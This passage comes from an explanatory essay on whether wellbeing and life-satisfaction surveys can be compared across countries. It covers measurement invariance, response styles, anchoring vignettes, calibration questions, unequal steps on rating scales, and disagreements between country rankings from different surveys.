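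In countries where the managers were older, they agreed more readily than their other answers would predict that they had got the important things in life. That makes sense, because older managers have had longer to get them. But age explained only part of the difference for that statement, and it didn't explain the differences for the other two.

Questionnaires that ask about separate parts of life have similar problems. The Personal Wellbeing Index asks people how satisfied they are with eight areas, including health, safety and religion or spirituality. Żemojtel-Piotrowska, Piotrowski and colleagues gave it to more than 5,500 university students for *Measurement Invariance of Personal Well-being Index (PWI-8) across 26 Countries*. To get an acceptable model, they had to let 74 of the 208 intercepts (one per question per country) differ. The intercept for the question about achievements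 differed more often in Asian countries, and the one for the question about feeling part of a community differed more often in Latin American countries. A few oddities came from translation. In Poland and Brazil, the questions about safety now and security in the future used the same word, so people's answers to them were unusually similar.

Questions about feelings may be more comparable across countries, at least within Europe. Sortheix and Weber (2023), in *Comparability and reliability of the positive and negative affect scales*, analysed European Social Survey answers about how often people had experienced feelings such as happiness, sadness and loneliness in the past week. Most of the intercepts were equal across nearly all of the two dozen or more countries in each round. However, these countries are much more alike than Nigeria and Japan, and that similarity may explain the result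 more than the fact that the questions were about feelings.

### Comparing averages when the test fails

Full scalar invariance is rare in studies of many countries, so researchers have developed ways to compare averages without it.

One approach, partial invariance, is to choose at least two questions whose intercepts seem equal across countries, call them anchors, and let the other intercepts vary. The anchors alone then determine how the countries compare. Jang and colleagues used "close to my ideal" and "I am satisfied with my life" as anchors. Chile scored highest, and Spain and Bulgaria lowest.

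The choice of anchors can decide the result. Suppose people in two countries give the same answers to the first three statements of the SWLS, but people in the second country score a point lower on the two about the past. If the first three statements are the anchors, people in both countries appear equally satisfied, and those in the second rate their past lower than their overall satisfaction would predict. If the two statements about the past are the anchors, people in the second country appear less satisfied, and they rate their present higher than their overall satisfaction would predict. Both interpretations fit the averages perfectly, so a researcher needs some other reason to prefer one of them.

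The alignment method makes this choice automatically. It first lets every loading and intercept differ between countries, then finds the country averages that leave the smallest differences in how the questions work, favoring a few large differences over many middling ones. In the example, it would flag two statements as working differently, because the alternative requires three. This is sensible if most questions work the same way in most countries, but if most are biased in the same direction, the method will flag the unbiased ones instead.

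Bengt Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov, who developed alignment, suggest a rough rule of trusting its results when fewer than a quarter of the loadings and intercepts differ. Jang and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the intercepts differed for three of the five statements. In the 65-nation study, 35% to 47% of the groups had a different intercept, depending on the statement.

Swami and colleagues used alignment to help build a partial model. They left out Iraq and Nigeria, which had contributed a lot of the misfit for their size, and the unreliable Arabic sample from the Emirates. That may be reasonable in a research paper, but an AI company with users in Nigeria can't leave them out. The team used the same two anchors as Jang and colleagues. One was "close to my ideal", which they chose partly because its loading was stable, although its intercept had held in only 38 of the 72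 groups, fewer than for any other statement. The partial model's CFI was .014 lower than that of the model with equal loadings, and its RMSEA was .029 higher. Both differences are outside the limits for equal intercepts, though the two models aren't strictly comparable because the partial one also lets some loadings vary.

The resulting ranking puts French-speaking Canada, Israel, and Bosnia and Herzegovina at the top. Ukraine, Japan and Taiwan are at the bottom, with Britain just above them. Britain's position is surprising enough to cast doubt on the samples, the anchors or both. Swami and colleagues advise against comparing raw SWLS averages between nations or languages, and recommend caution even with adjusted averages.

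The adjustments often change the results less than the failed tests would suggest. Jang and colleagues' ranking of the 26 countries by raw scores correlated at .95 with the ranking from the partial model. Żemojtel-Piotrowska and colleagues found the same correlation between raw and adjusted averages, but they still concluded that nobody should compare the raw scores.

A correlation of .95 leaves more room for error than it seems to. Predictions of a country's adjusted average from its raw one are typically off by about 0.3 of the standard deviation across countries. An error of that size hardly affects a comparison between the top and bottom of a list, but it can easily reverse the order of two countries near the middle. Both sets of averages also come from the same answers, so anything that pushes all of a country's answers up or down will distort both, and the correlation will stay high.

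### Twelve questions about flourishing

The test is harder to interpret for a questionnaire that covers several parts of life. The Secure Flourishing Index, Harvard's twelve questions, has six underlying factors, one for each domain, while the SWLS has one. *Evaluating measurement (non)-invariance of the Secure Flourishing Index* reports a test of the index with 124,993 people from the second wave of the Global Flourishing Study.

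The researchers used a method that lets every part of the model vary with a person's country, age and gender. They started by assuming each possible effect was either practically zero or possibly large, then used the data to determine which. The six-part structure was much the same everywhere. But for each of the twelve questions, at least one part of the model, such as the intercept or the loading, differed in at least one country. The intercepts of five questions also varied with age. The researchers conclude that the index is partially invariant.

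A question could easily fail in at least one country, because the study covered 23 countries, with an average of more than 5,000 people in each, and several parts of the model could shift. A questionnaire with only small flaws could have produced the same result. To know how misleading a comparison between, say, Kenya and Sweden would be, one would need the size of the shifts for those two countries.

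The correlations between the six domains also differed between countries. In one country, people with a strong sense of purpose may usually also have close friends and enough money, while in another these things may be only weakly related. A high total can therefore describe quite different lives, even if everyone agrees on how to weight the domains. These differences don't make any single question invalid.

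Some of a questionnaire's domains may be closer to flourishing than others. *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index*, a study of 1,217 adults, found that happiness and life satisfaction, mental health, and meaning clustered together and contributed most to a general flourishing factor. Character and relationships formed a separate cluster. Some answers about character also looked like attempts to make a good impression.

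Statistics can show that a question works differently in another country, but finding out what people there thought it meant requires asking them. In 2021, before the Global Flourishing Study began, Gallup's local partners tested a draft of the survey by telephone in 22 countries. They also asked 116 people to explain in their own words what five of the questions were asking. Two of the five resemble questions in the Secure Flourishing Index. One is about whether the things a person does are worthwhile, and the other is about whether the person gives up some happiness now for more later.

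Over 95% of the explanations matched the question, and each question had a common core of meaning. For example, people nearly everywhere understood that giving up happiness now meant making a sacrifice. Beyond that core, interpretations varied a lot. In Kenya, some people took "worthwhile" to mean being content, and others took it to mean benefiting themselves and other people. In Egypt, explanations of the question about giving up happiness varied so much that the analysts couldn't agree on any summary. When asked about belonging to a group that faces discrimination, people in most countries thought of religion, but those in the Philippines also thought of fraternities and gangs.

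About five interviews per country are too few to conclude much about Egyptians or Filipinos. Two of five Filipinos misunderstood the question about worthwhile activities, but another five might all have understood it. The interviews do make it unlikely that people in different countries are answering completely different questions. The analysts advise treating the same question in two countries as closely related but not identical, which fits the statistical results fairly well.

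### Is the test too strict?

Some researchers think that good questionnaires can fail these tests. The political scientist Christian Welzel has argued this for years, often with Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey. In *Non-invariance?* (2023), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues call the problem overstated and its causes misunderstood. Their own example is a measure of values, not wellbeing, but the argument would apply to both.

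They argue that much of the failure arises because the scales have a top and a bottom. If a country's average on a 1 to 7 scale is 4, the standard deviation of its answers can be as large as 3. If the average is 6.5, it can't exceed about 1.7, because most people are at or near the top. When answers can vary less, they can also covary less, so the loadings and intercepts can differ between countries even if everyone understands the questions in the same way. If this is right, the countries it is most important to compare, the very satisfied and the very dissatisfied, will be the most likely to fail.

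Welzel also thinks researchers should judge a measure by how well it predicts other things. In a statement that Rudnev published on his website (*Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, 2016), Welzel complains that colleagues reject measures whose items don't correlate neatly with one another, even when those measures are strongly related to everything they should be. Welzel and colleagues report that failing the test made no difference to such relationships in their data.

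In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) raise three objections to Welzel and colleagues, one of which concerns how answers relate to the value being measured. The invariance test treats answers as symptoms of an underlying value, as a fever and a cough can both be symptoms of flu. Welzel and colleagues think of a value more as a sum of parts, like a household's wealth, where a house and a savings account both count even if people who own one rarely have the other. Meuleman and colleagues argue that Welzel and colleagues haven't given enough reason to see values this way, and that they ignore how much harder this view makes it to check whether a measure is valid.

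This objection may be right about values, but flourishing looks much more like a sum of parts. Money and friendship can both matter even if people who have one are no more likely to have the other, so a low correlation between the domains is no argument against the Secure Flourishing Index. Each part must still be comparable across countries, just as a survey that adds up houses and savings must value houses in the same currency everywhere.

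Meuleman and colleagues also reject the argument about the ends of the scale. Some statistical models treat answers as ordered categories with a top and a bottom. Sortheix and Weber used one and still had to let some intercepts differ between European countries. So arithmetic can explain some failures but probably not all. It also doesn't easily explain why the trouble with the SWLS involves modest answers about past achievements.

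Their objection to judging a measure by its correlations with other variables seems the most damaging. Suppose people in richer countries are more satisfied, but also tend to choose higher numbers for reasons unrelated to satisfaction. Life satisfaction scores will then correlate strongly with national income, which will look like proof that the measure works, even though part of the correlation comes from the bias the researcher wanted to rule out. Researchers therefore have to assume some comparability before they can use these correlations as evidence for it.

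Welzel maintains his position in *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023), which responds with a mathematical proof that differences between group averages on closed scales produce failures of invariance. In the wider debate, *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that invariance tests are rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology, while *The dire disregard of measurement invariance testing in psychological science* (2025) criticizes psychologists for neglecting them.

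Whether questionnaire scores are comparable enough across countries depends on what the comparison is for. A political scientist testing whether satisfaction rises with income across 60 countries can tolerate errors in individual countries' scores, as long as the errors are unrelated to income. Someone deciding whether Kenyans or Filipinos need help more can't tolerate such errors, because data from the other 58 countries won't cancel out the errors in those two scores.

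### What a pass would leave open

Even perfect scalar invariance wouldn't show that two countries have the same scale. The test for invariance compares questions with each other, so it can only detect differences that affect some questions more than others.

Write the model for question *j* as *X*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*W* + *e*ⱼ, where *X*ⱼ is the answer, *a*ⱼ the intercept, *b*ⱼ the loading, *W* latent wellbeing and *e*ⱼ the error. Suppose every intercept in one country is lower by *c* × *b*ⱼ. Then:

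*X*ⱼ = (*a*ⱼ − *cb*ⱼ) + *b*ⱼ*W* + *e*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ(*W* − *c*) + *e*ⱼ

The right-hand side describes a country with normal intercepts whose people are worse off by *c*. The two countries would produce identical data. If all five loadings are 1, and people in one country mark themselves down by a point on every statement, the test will show equal intercepts and a less satisfied population. A general habit of avoiding high numbers could lower every answer in this way.

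Loadings have the same weakness. If every loading in a country is half the usual size, the data look the same as if the loadings were normal and people's satisfaction varied half as much. The 65-nation study found that the five loadings keep roughly the same proportions to each other across countries, but it couldn't show that they have the same absolute size.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that people have the same concept in mind. Swami and colleagues mention interviews in which German students connected life satisfaction with basic needs such as having a place to live, while Chinese students connected it with good living conditions such as a high income. In another study, elderly men in Britain mostly described satisfaction as contentment and coming to terms with life, while elderly men in India mostly described it as closeness to their children.

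A widower in Leeds and another in Jaipur might both answer 6 to all five statements on the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS). The statements may have the same loadings and intercepts for both men, because each man answers from one overall judgement of his life. But if their children stopped calling, the man in Jaipur might drop to 3 while the man in Leeds dropped to 5. We can't tell from their five ratings whether they have different concepts of a satisfying life, or the same concept and different needs.

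Researchers can't run the test in this form on the single questions that governments and the World Happiness Report rely on, because there is no second question to compare them with. Sortheix and Weber point out that country rankings often use single questions without any check that the answers are comparable. To find out whether people across a whole country rate their lives too low, researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as how people there rate something other than their own lives.

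## Do people in different cultures use rating scales in the same way?

Some people avoid the ends of a rating scale whatever they are rating, and others hardly ever use the middle. Psychologists call these habits response styles. If a response style is more common in one country than in another, their average wellbeing scores can differ even when their people live equally well.

### What the habits do to an average

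Research mostly covers three response styles. Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding is a preference for the middle. Acquiescent responding is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, though some researchers use the term for giving high ratings in general.

Suppose five people in a fairly satisfied country would answer 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 without such a habit. The table shows the result if every answer moves one point away from the middle, one point towards it, or one point up. An answer of 4 is already in the middle, so it changes only in the last case.

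| Habit | Answers | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Extreme | 2, 4, 6, 6, 7 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Midpoint | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Acquiescent | 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5.6 | 1.0 |

In a less satisfied country, five people would answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, for an average of 3.4. The true gap between the countries is 1.2 points. If people in both countries prefer the ends of the scale, the second average falls to 3.0 and the gap grows to 2.0. If they prefer the middle, the gap shrinks to 0.4. So a response habit can distort the comparison even when both countries share it.

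Some evidence suggests that people in different countries use rating scales differently when they rate their lives. *Personality traits and academic performance* cites research in which Americans used the ends of a life satisfaction scale more than the Dutch did. A 2018 study by Márquez-Padilla and Álvarez found that a country's average wellbeing answers are related to the pass marks in its schools. People may carry the idea of a good mark they grew up with into surveys, but countries with different school systems also differ in many other ways.

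### Agreement and the form of the question

Agreement bias is a particular problem for the Satisfaction With Life Scale, because agreeing with any of its five statements raises the score. A bias of one point per statement adds five points to the total, which ranges from 5 to 35.

A questionnaire can cancel out a constant tendency to agree by including equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Researchers score negative statements, such as "My life is far from what I want", in reverse, so a tendency to agree lowers the score on these by as much as it raises the score on positive ones. This doesn't cancel out extreme responding, because a satisfied person who prefers the ends of the scale agrees strongly with the positive statements and disagrees strongly with the negative ones, so both answers raise their score. The usual 0 to 10 question about life satisfaction has no statement to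 agree with, but a preference for high numbers would still affect the answers.

Another option is to stop asking people whether they agree. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues compared two question formats in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, using answers from 7,122 adults in 55 cultural groups across 33 nations. One format was the usual agree-or-disagree scale, with 19 statements on subjects such as community life and whether people can change. The other gave 21 short portraits of people with different values, such as a woman who finds it important to be creative, and asked respondents how much each person was like them.

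About a quarter of the variation in acquiescence (the tendency to agree regardless of content) lay between cultural groups, and the rest between people in the same group. This was true both when people rated ordinary statements and when they compared themselves with portraits of other people, but different groups scored high in each format. People agreed more with ordinary statements in cultures that emphasise harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence, and more readily saw themselves in the portraits in cultures that emphasise self-reliance and consistency. The two measures of acquiescence were only weakly related, while extreme responding (the tendency to choose the ends of the scale) was much more consistent across the formats.

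The statements and portraits covered different subjects, which may explain part of the contrast. A person who says most portraits are like her may just care about many things. Smith and colleagues reply that differences in subject matter should have affected extreme responding as well. This supports their case, but a habit of choosing the ends of the scale may depend less on the subject than a habit of agreeing does. If Smith and colleagues are right, replacing the SWLS statements with portraits of satisfied people would change which countries get inflated scores but wouldn't remove the inflation.

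Still, the habits seem fairly stable within one format. An earlier analysis by Smith found that countries' levels of acquiescence correlated at .5 to .7 across most of the large surveys it examined, even though the surveys had different questions and samples.

### Thirty imaginary people

Researchers can separate a response style from the thing being rated by giving everyone the same thing to rate. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) did this with 2,965 university students in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*. They wanted to explain why people in poorer countries, where lives are shorter, rate themselves as more conscientious (organised, dutiful and self-disciplined) than people in richer countries do. This is odd because, within a country, conscientious people are usually wealthier and live longer.

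The students first rated themselves on six five-point scales, such as one from "spontaneous, careless, thoughtless" to "cautious, reflective, careful". They then used the same scales to rate 30 imaginary people, whose short descriptions ranged from very low to very high conscientiousness. Because everyone rated the same 30 people, a student who kept choosing the ends of the scales presumably did so out of habit.

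The team excluded answers in the exact middle of the scale and calculated what share of each student's remaining ratings were at the ends. Students in Hong Kong, South Korea, Germany and Japan used the ends least, while students in Poland and in several African and Southeast Asian samples used them a lot. The highest rate was in Changchun, a city in north-eastern China, and the lowest was in Hong Kong, so a single correction for "Chinese response style" would have been badly wrong for at least one of them. Translation can't explain all such differences, since students in Hong Kong and Beijing answered the same Chinese version and still differed.

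The researchers then used regression to remove the part of self-rated conscientiousness that the students' response styles predicted. This made almost no difference for individual students, whose original and corrected scores correlated at .98. But the rankings of the 22 samples before and after correction correlated at only .68. Hong Kong rose 11 places, Germany 8 and South Korea 7, while Malaysia and Changchun fell 7, and Burkina Faso, the Philippines and Poland fell 6.

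Country rankings can change this much even when individual scores barely change, because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. The difference between a careful student and a careless one in the same city cancels out, but a habit that most students in the city share stays in the average. An AI company that found response styles mattered little among its users in one country would therefore learn little about how they affect comparisons between countries.

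The correction also weakened the puzzling link with wealth. The correlation between conscientiousness and national income per person went from −.71 to −.33, and the one with life expectancy from −.65 to −.26. This fits the idea that response styles partly produced these correlations, but a less surprising result isn't necessarily more accurate. Regression removes everything that varies with extreme responding, including any real differences in conscientiousness. Mõttus and colleagues acknowledge that living among conscientious people might lead to more extreme ratings, but they find this unlikely because being conscientious includes being cautious.

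The study shows how a country ranking can go wrong, but we can't use it to estimate how wrong existing wellbeing rankings are. Average conscientiousness was above the middle of the scale in nearly all the samples, so extreme responding raised those averages. Average life satisfaction is above the middle in some countries and below it in others, so extreme responding would raise some averages and lower others. Students are also a narrow group, and people may use a scale from 0 to 10 differently from a five-point one.

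### Described lives as a common yardstick

The 30 descriptions were anchoring vignettes, a method that the political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced in 2004. For life satisfaction, a vignette might describe a widow with a small pension, bad knees and two close friends. Suppose Anna and Peter both rate their own lives at 5, but Anna gives the widow 4 and Peter gives her 6. If both understand the widow's life in the same way, Anna is more satisfied than Peter despite their equal ratings, because she places herself above the widow and he places himself below her. With several vignettes, a researcher can estimate the range of satisfaction that each number covers for different groups of people.

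This can correct for different standards as well as response styles. A student surrounded by very hard-working classmates may call herself lazy because she compares herself with them. *Comparability of self-reported conscientiousness across 21 countries* used the same 30 descriptions to look for such national standards and found only modest support for them. A preference for the ends of the scale better explained the odd country ranking.

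The method works only if people rate the widow's life in the same way as their own, and if they all have the same life in mind. The economist Angus Deaton has questioned the second condition, because people differ in how well they can imagine someone else's situation and may fill in missing details from their own. Across cultures, even the details they are given can suggest different lives. If the widow lives alone, a reader in Stockholm may picture independence, while a reader in Jaipur may wonder why her children have abandoned her. They may rate her life 7 and 3 because the lives they imagine differ in quality, and researchers who apply the correction would then mistake this for a difference in how the two readers use numbers.

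The Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to compare charities by their effect on wellbeing, reviewed this kind of research and found that answers generally aren't perfectly comparable, but that the bias is usually too small to turn a positive effect into a negative one. This is fairly reassuring for judging whether a programme helps at all, but less so for ranking twenty programmes in twenty countries, where the sizes of the effects matter.

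### A shift and a stretch for each person

To avoid some of the trouble with described lives, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, also asked people to rate shapes. Each of their "calibration questions" should have the same true answer for everyone. Nine were visual, such as how dark a grey circle is, how curvy a line is, or how large a region of a fictional continent is. Another nine were vignettes on fairly concrete subjects, such as being able to remember things. People answered with the same slider they used to rate their wellbeing, from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible").

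Suppose the average person rates three circles at 30, 50 and 70, and Rosa rates them at 40, 55 and 70. Her answers follow the formula

Rosa's answer = 17.5 + 0.75 × the average person's answer

The 17.5 is her shift and the 0.75 is her stretch. If she uses the slider in the same way to rate her satisfaction with her life, her 55 is equivalent to the average person's 50, and her 70 is equivalent to the average person's 70. When her rating rises from 55 to 70, it rises by 15 points, but the average person's would rise by 20 for the same improvement. An AI that added up raw changes would undercount her improvement by a quarter.

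In his notes on the paper, *Comments on* (2026), the economist Caspar Kaiser lists four assumptions behind the method:

1. Each person's use of the scale is a shifted and stretched version of everyone else's. Someone who squeezes every bad state into 0 to 10 but otherwise uses the slider normally doesn't fit.
2. Everyone perceives the calibration questions in the same way.
3. People use the scale for their wellbeing as they do for the calibration questions.
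4. Random errors in different answers are independent of each other.

The visual questions make the second assumption much easier to accept, because people's views about what children owe their parents, for example, don't affect how they judge a circle. But they make the third assumption harder to accept. Someone who thinks boasting is rude has a reason to understate how good their own life is, but not how dark a circle is. If this kind of modesty is more common in some countries, the circles won't reveal it. Vignettes might not reveal it either, because calling a stranger's life excellent isn't boasting.

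The researchers recruited the main sample through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. It consisted of 3,358 people in the United States who passed quality checks. People who gave higher numbers to the shapes also tended to give higher numbers to their own wellbeing, but the correlation was only .12, compared with .39 for the vignettes. The vignettes may capture more of the rating habits that affect wellbeing scores, or people may have projected their own lives onto them. The researchers had in fact told people to imagine that everything a vignette left out was the same as in their own life.

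Correcting for scale use made little difference to the usual findings about life satisfaction, such as how much lower it is among the unemployed, but it made more difference for anxiety. The example of Rosa suggests why, since her answers match the average person's at 70 but differ lower down. In the survey, groups such as people with and without full-time jobs also gave similar answers to calibration questions that averaged near 70, but often diverged on those that averaged near 55. Average life satisfaction was close to 70, and the average for lack of anxiety was near 55. A country where life satisfaction averages 45 could therefore need a much larger correction than these Americans did, even for the same question.

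As a check, the researchers asked people how tall they were, both on the slider and in feet and inches. If the slider had matched real height perfectly, the standardised coefficient between the two would have been 1. It was 0.49 before the correction and 0.85 after, and for weight it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. The correction clearly removed something unrelated to height and weight, although part of the improvement came from allowing for random error in people's answers.

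The method works better for groups than for individuals. With only a few calibration questions, a corrected score for one person is biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and relationships instead. They also found that only about half of the variation in people's shifts lasted over a typical gap of seven weeks, compared with nearly 90% for stretches. This is a problem for an app that compares a user's answers before and after a change. A fixed shift would cancel out, but a shift that varies from month to month can look like a change in the user's life.

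Kaiser considers the modest effect on life satisfaction results good news if it holds broadly, but asked in March 2026 whether findings from an American online sample would carry over to other cultures. Kaiser and the economist Alberto Prati had already assessed the paper for The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, and both rated its methods very highly. Prati doubted that large surveys would have room for enough calibration questions, and suspected that the cost explains why vignettes haven't caught on in twenty years. In late 2025, a revised version was still forthcoming, with data from the Understanding America Study, a large representative sample. Those data should show whether the results hold outside Mechanical Turk, but not whether they hold in other cultures. The Unjournal listed whether calibration works in low- and middle-income countries as an open question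 for its March 2026 workshop.

### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Even if everyone used the scale identically, averages could still mislead, because averaging assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is the same amount of satisfaction as the step from 8 to 9, which may not be true.

Suppose everyone in country A answers 6, while in country B half answer 3 and half answer 8. A averages 6 and B averages 5.5. Now suppose each step between 3 and 6 represents 0.8 units of satisfaction, and each step between 6 and 8 represents 1.25. The people in B who answered 3 are then 2.4 units less satisfied than the people in A, and those who answered 8 are 2.5 units more satisfied. B is now more satisfied on average, although nobody has changed an answer and higher answers still mean more satisfaction.

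The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that this problem affects nearly everything researchers have concluded from such scales. As Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) describe the argument in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, some way of renumbering the answers while keeping their order can reverse virtually any finding. People who give the same answer may also differ in how satisfied they are, so the answers alone can't show which group is better off.

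In a 2023 reply, Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik showed when relabelling can reverse a result. It can do so only if the difference between the groups favours one group in part of the scale and the other group elsewhere, as in the example, where B has more people at 8 but also more at 3. If half of B's people had answered 7 and half had answered 8, no relabelling could have put A ahead. Kaiser and Vendrik set aside differences between people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur think those differences matter little in practice, because discrete and continuous versions of a life satisfaction scale led to nearly identical results.

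How much to worry then depends on how unequal the steps are. Kaiser and Lepinteur measure this with

*C* = standard deviation of the steps / largest possible standard deviation

*C* is 0 if all steps are equal, and 1 if one step covers the whole scale and the others cover none of it. In the example, a *C* of only about 0.05 is enough to put B ahead, provided the other steps are equal.

In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to place the numbers 0 to 10 along a line, spaced as they had understood them when rating their lives. The numbers started in random positions so that the screen wouldn't suggest equal gaps. Among the 883 people who passed all the checks, the average *C* was about 0.17. Roughly a third said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a *C* above 0.5. Other methods mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17.

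They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. They could reverse the direction of about 60% of the estimates if they allowed any relabelling that preserves the order, and about 25% if the steps were only about as unequal as people reported. Most of that 25% were already weak results. Hardly any of the statistically significant main findings changed direction under a plausible relabelling. Bond and Lang seem to be right that relabelling can reverse findings in principle, but people don't appear to use the scale in ways that would overturn well-supported ones.

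Estimates of the relative sizes of effects are much less secure. In data from more than a million Americans, unemployment was associated with a fall in wellbeing as large as the rise associated with an extra $226,000 a year for someone on a median income. That figure assumes that the steps between points on the rating scale are equal. If they are as unequal as people reported, it could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. This uncertainty matters if an AI system has to choose between creating jobs and handing out money, but not if it only has to determine whether unemployment is bad for people.

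The survey is of limited use for comparing cultures because it covered only two rich, English-speaking countries, and *C* measures how unequal the steps are, not where the large ones lie. Two countries could both have an average *C* of 0.17 even if the large steps were near the bottom of the scale in one and near the top in the other. A rise from 3 to 4 would then mean a big improvement in the first country and a small one in the second.

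### Could a correction remove real wellbeing?

A response style may be part of how people in a culture experience their lives, but these corrections treat it as an error. Mõttus and colleagues suggest that East Asians may use the ends of scales less because of dialectical thinking, which includes expecting good and bad to exist together and change over time. A woman in Seoul who thinks this way may rate her life at 5 because she sees it as mixed. If a researcher moves her answer to 7 to match an American pattern, the new number may be less accurate.

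Some corrections are very vulnerable to this objection. One common method subtracts each person's average across all questions from each of their answers. Someone who gives 9 to her health, her work, her marriage and her friendships ends up with four zeros, and so does someone who gives 3 to everything. That may be tolerable in a study of values, where researchers often want to know what people care about most, but in a study of wellbeing it erases the difference between a good life and a bad one. Regression is less drastic, but it also removes real differences in wellbeing if happier countries happen to use the ends of the scale more. Smith and colleagues warn about this kind of overcorrection. They think researchers should always estimate response styles, but should decide whether to remove them based on what is being measured.

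Calibration questions deal with the objection better. Suppose a good mood makes people happier and also makes them give higher numbers to everything. A man in a good mood rates a circle 5 points higher than usual and his happiness 15 points higher. Subtracting the 5 points leaves 10, which is the real increase in his happiness if he uses the slider in the same way for both.

Calibration questions could also help show what the woman in Seoul means by her 5. If she rates the darkness of a nearly black circle at 60 out of 100, she probably avoids high numbers in general, and her life may be better than her answer suggests. If she uses the whole scale for circles but gives middling ratings to every life, even those of clearly fortunate strangers, she seems to have a different view of what makes a life go well. Correcting her score with circles would preserve that view, but correcting it with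 vignettes would remove it. The choice of calibration questions therefore partly determines what counts as an error, and a company that used only vignettes could erase a cultural difference it meant to respect.

If she rates strangers' lives high and only her own low, she may be modest, or her life may really be worse. Correcting for modesty makes sense even if modesty is part of living well where she comes from, because something that makes her life better shouldn't lower her score. Whoever runs the survey could respect her modesty and still conclude that her life is probably better than a 5.

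To tell whether low ratings reflect modesty or a worse life, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on ratings. Behaviour is more promising than asking a person's friends, who may share her rating habits. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite a 2022 study by Kaiser and Andrew Oswald in which people's satisfaction with their jobs and homes predicted whether they later left them. If Koreans who rate their jobs at 5 quit as rarely as Americans who rate theirs at 7, the two groups may be about equally satisfied. But the similar quit rates could instead reflect differences in savings, labour laws and chances of finding another job.

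## Do country comparisons survive a change of question or survey?

If a country's average reflects how well its people live, it should keep roughly the same rank when researchers reword the question or use a different survey. In *Are international happiness rankings reliable?*, Christopher Barrington-Leigh of McGill University tested this by comparing life satisfaction and Cantril ladder scores from the Gallup World Poll and the Global Flourishing Study, along with life satisfaction scores from the World Values Survey, which doesn't include the ladder.

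In the Gallup poll, the choice of question made little difference to how countries ranked. Respondents answered both questions between 2007 and 2010, and the two country rankings correlated at 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. Respondents in the Global Flourishing Study also answered both questions, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.59.

| Rankings compared | Countries | Correlation | Countries that move by more than a quarter of the list |
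|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup satisfaction, Gallup ladder | 22 | 0.94 | 0% |
| Flourishing Study satisfaction, Flourishing Study ladder | 22 | 0.59 | 27% |
| Gallup ladder, Flourishing Study ladder | 21 | 0.80 | 14% |
| World Values satisfaction, Flourishing Study satisfaction | 21 | 0.56 | 24% |
| World Values satisfaction, Flourishing Study ladder | 21 | 0.75 | 19% |
| World Values satisfaction, Gallup satisfaction | 74 | 0.69 | 28% |
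| World Values satisfaction, Gallup ladder | 76 | 0.66 | 37% |

The World Values satisfaction ranking agrees better with the Flourishing Study's ladder than with its satisfaction question, although one would expect the opposite. This is weak evidence, because with only 21 countries, a correlation of 0.56 could easily have been 0.3 or 0.75 for a different set of countries. The contrast between 0.94 and 0.59 is more reliable because both figures cover the same 22 countries.

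Bangladesh averages 3.1 points higher on satisfaction in the World Values Survey than on Gallup's ladder, and China 2.4 points higher, while in Canada and the United States the two averages differ by at most 0.1. The gaps between the surveys are generally small in English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, and largest in Latin America, Africa and South Asia. The countries that top the World Happiness Report, which uses Gallup's ladder, don't top the World Values Survey ranking.

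The editors of the World Happiness Report still consider a single question about life as a whole "globally comparable". Helliwell, Layard and colleagues defend it in *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best* against researchers who want a flourishing index with several parts. The ladder has the best agreement between surveys, at 0.80, but three of the 21 countries still shift by more than a quarter of the list from one survey to another. A funding board that relied on the ranking wouldn't know in advance which three.

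### Simple explanations that fail

The two questions may measure different things. The ladder may depend more on income, for example, and satisfaction more on family. Or people in some countries may understand one of the questions differently. In either case, each question should still rank countries similarly in every survey. But African countries average 1.8 points higher in the World Values Survey than in the Gallup poll on nearly the same satisfaction question. A bad translation could explain this gap only if the two surveys translated the question differently.

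Egypt comes near the top of the Flourishing Study's satisfaction ranking but near the bottom of its ladder ranking. This counts against the explanation that each survey has its own slant, because a slant that made Egyptians sound happier in this study should have raised their answers to both questions.

The order of the questions doesn't explain it in any simple way either. Both surveys ask about the ladder before satisfaction, and people might stick to the number they gave first. That should happen more in the Flourishing Study, which has only two questions in between and whose interviewers tell people to keep picturing the ladder. Gallup put the satisfaction question near the end of a long interview. Yet the two answers agree less closely in the Flourishing Study than in Gallup's survey.

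Barrington-Leigh also argues that the differences between surveys don't come from changes in the countries themselves, because Gallup's ladder averages are very stable from year to year and differ from the Flourishing Study's averages in a consistent way. He concludes that how people interpret the questions, or how they answer them, must vary with the wording, the survey and the country all at once.

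The way people take a survey may partly explain why country rankings differ. People may describe their lives more favourably to an interviewer than on a web form, and the size of that effect could depend on local manners. In *A critique of eight country studies using the Global Flourishing Study*, the economist David Blanchflower (2026) criticises nine papers based on the study for ignoring this effect. Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, which helps to run the study, calls this kind of criticism quite reasonable. But Egyptians answer both questions in the same interview, so the format alone can't explain why the two rankings place Egypt so differently.

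### Zeros, fives and tens

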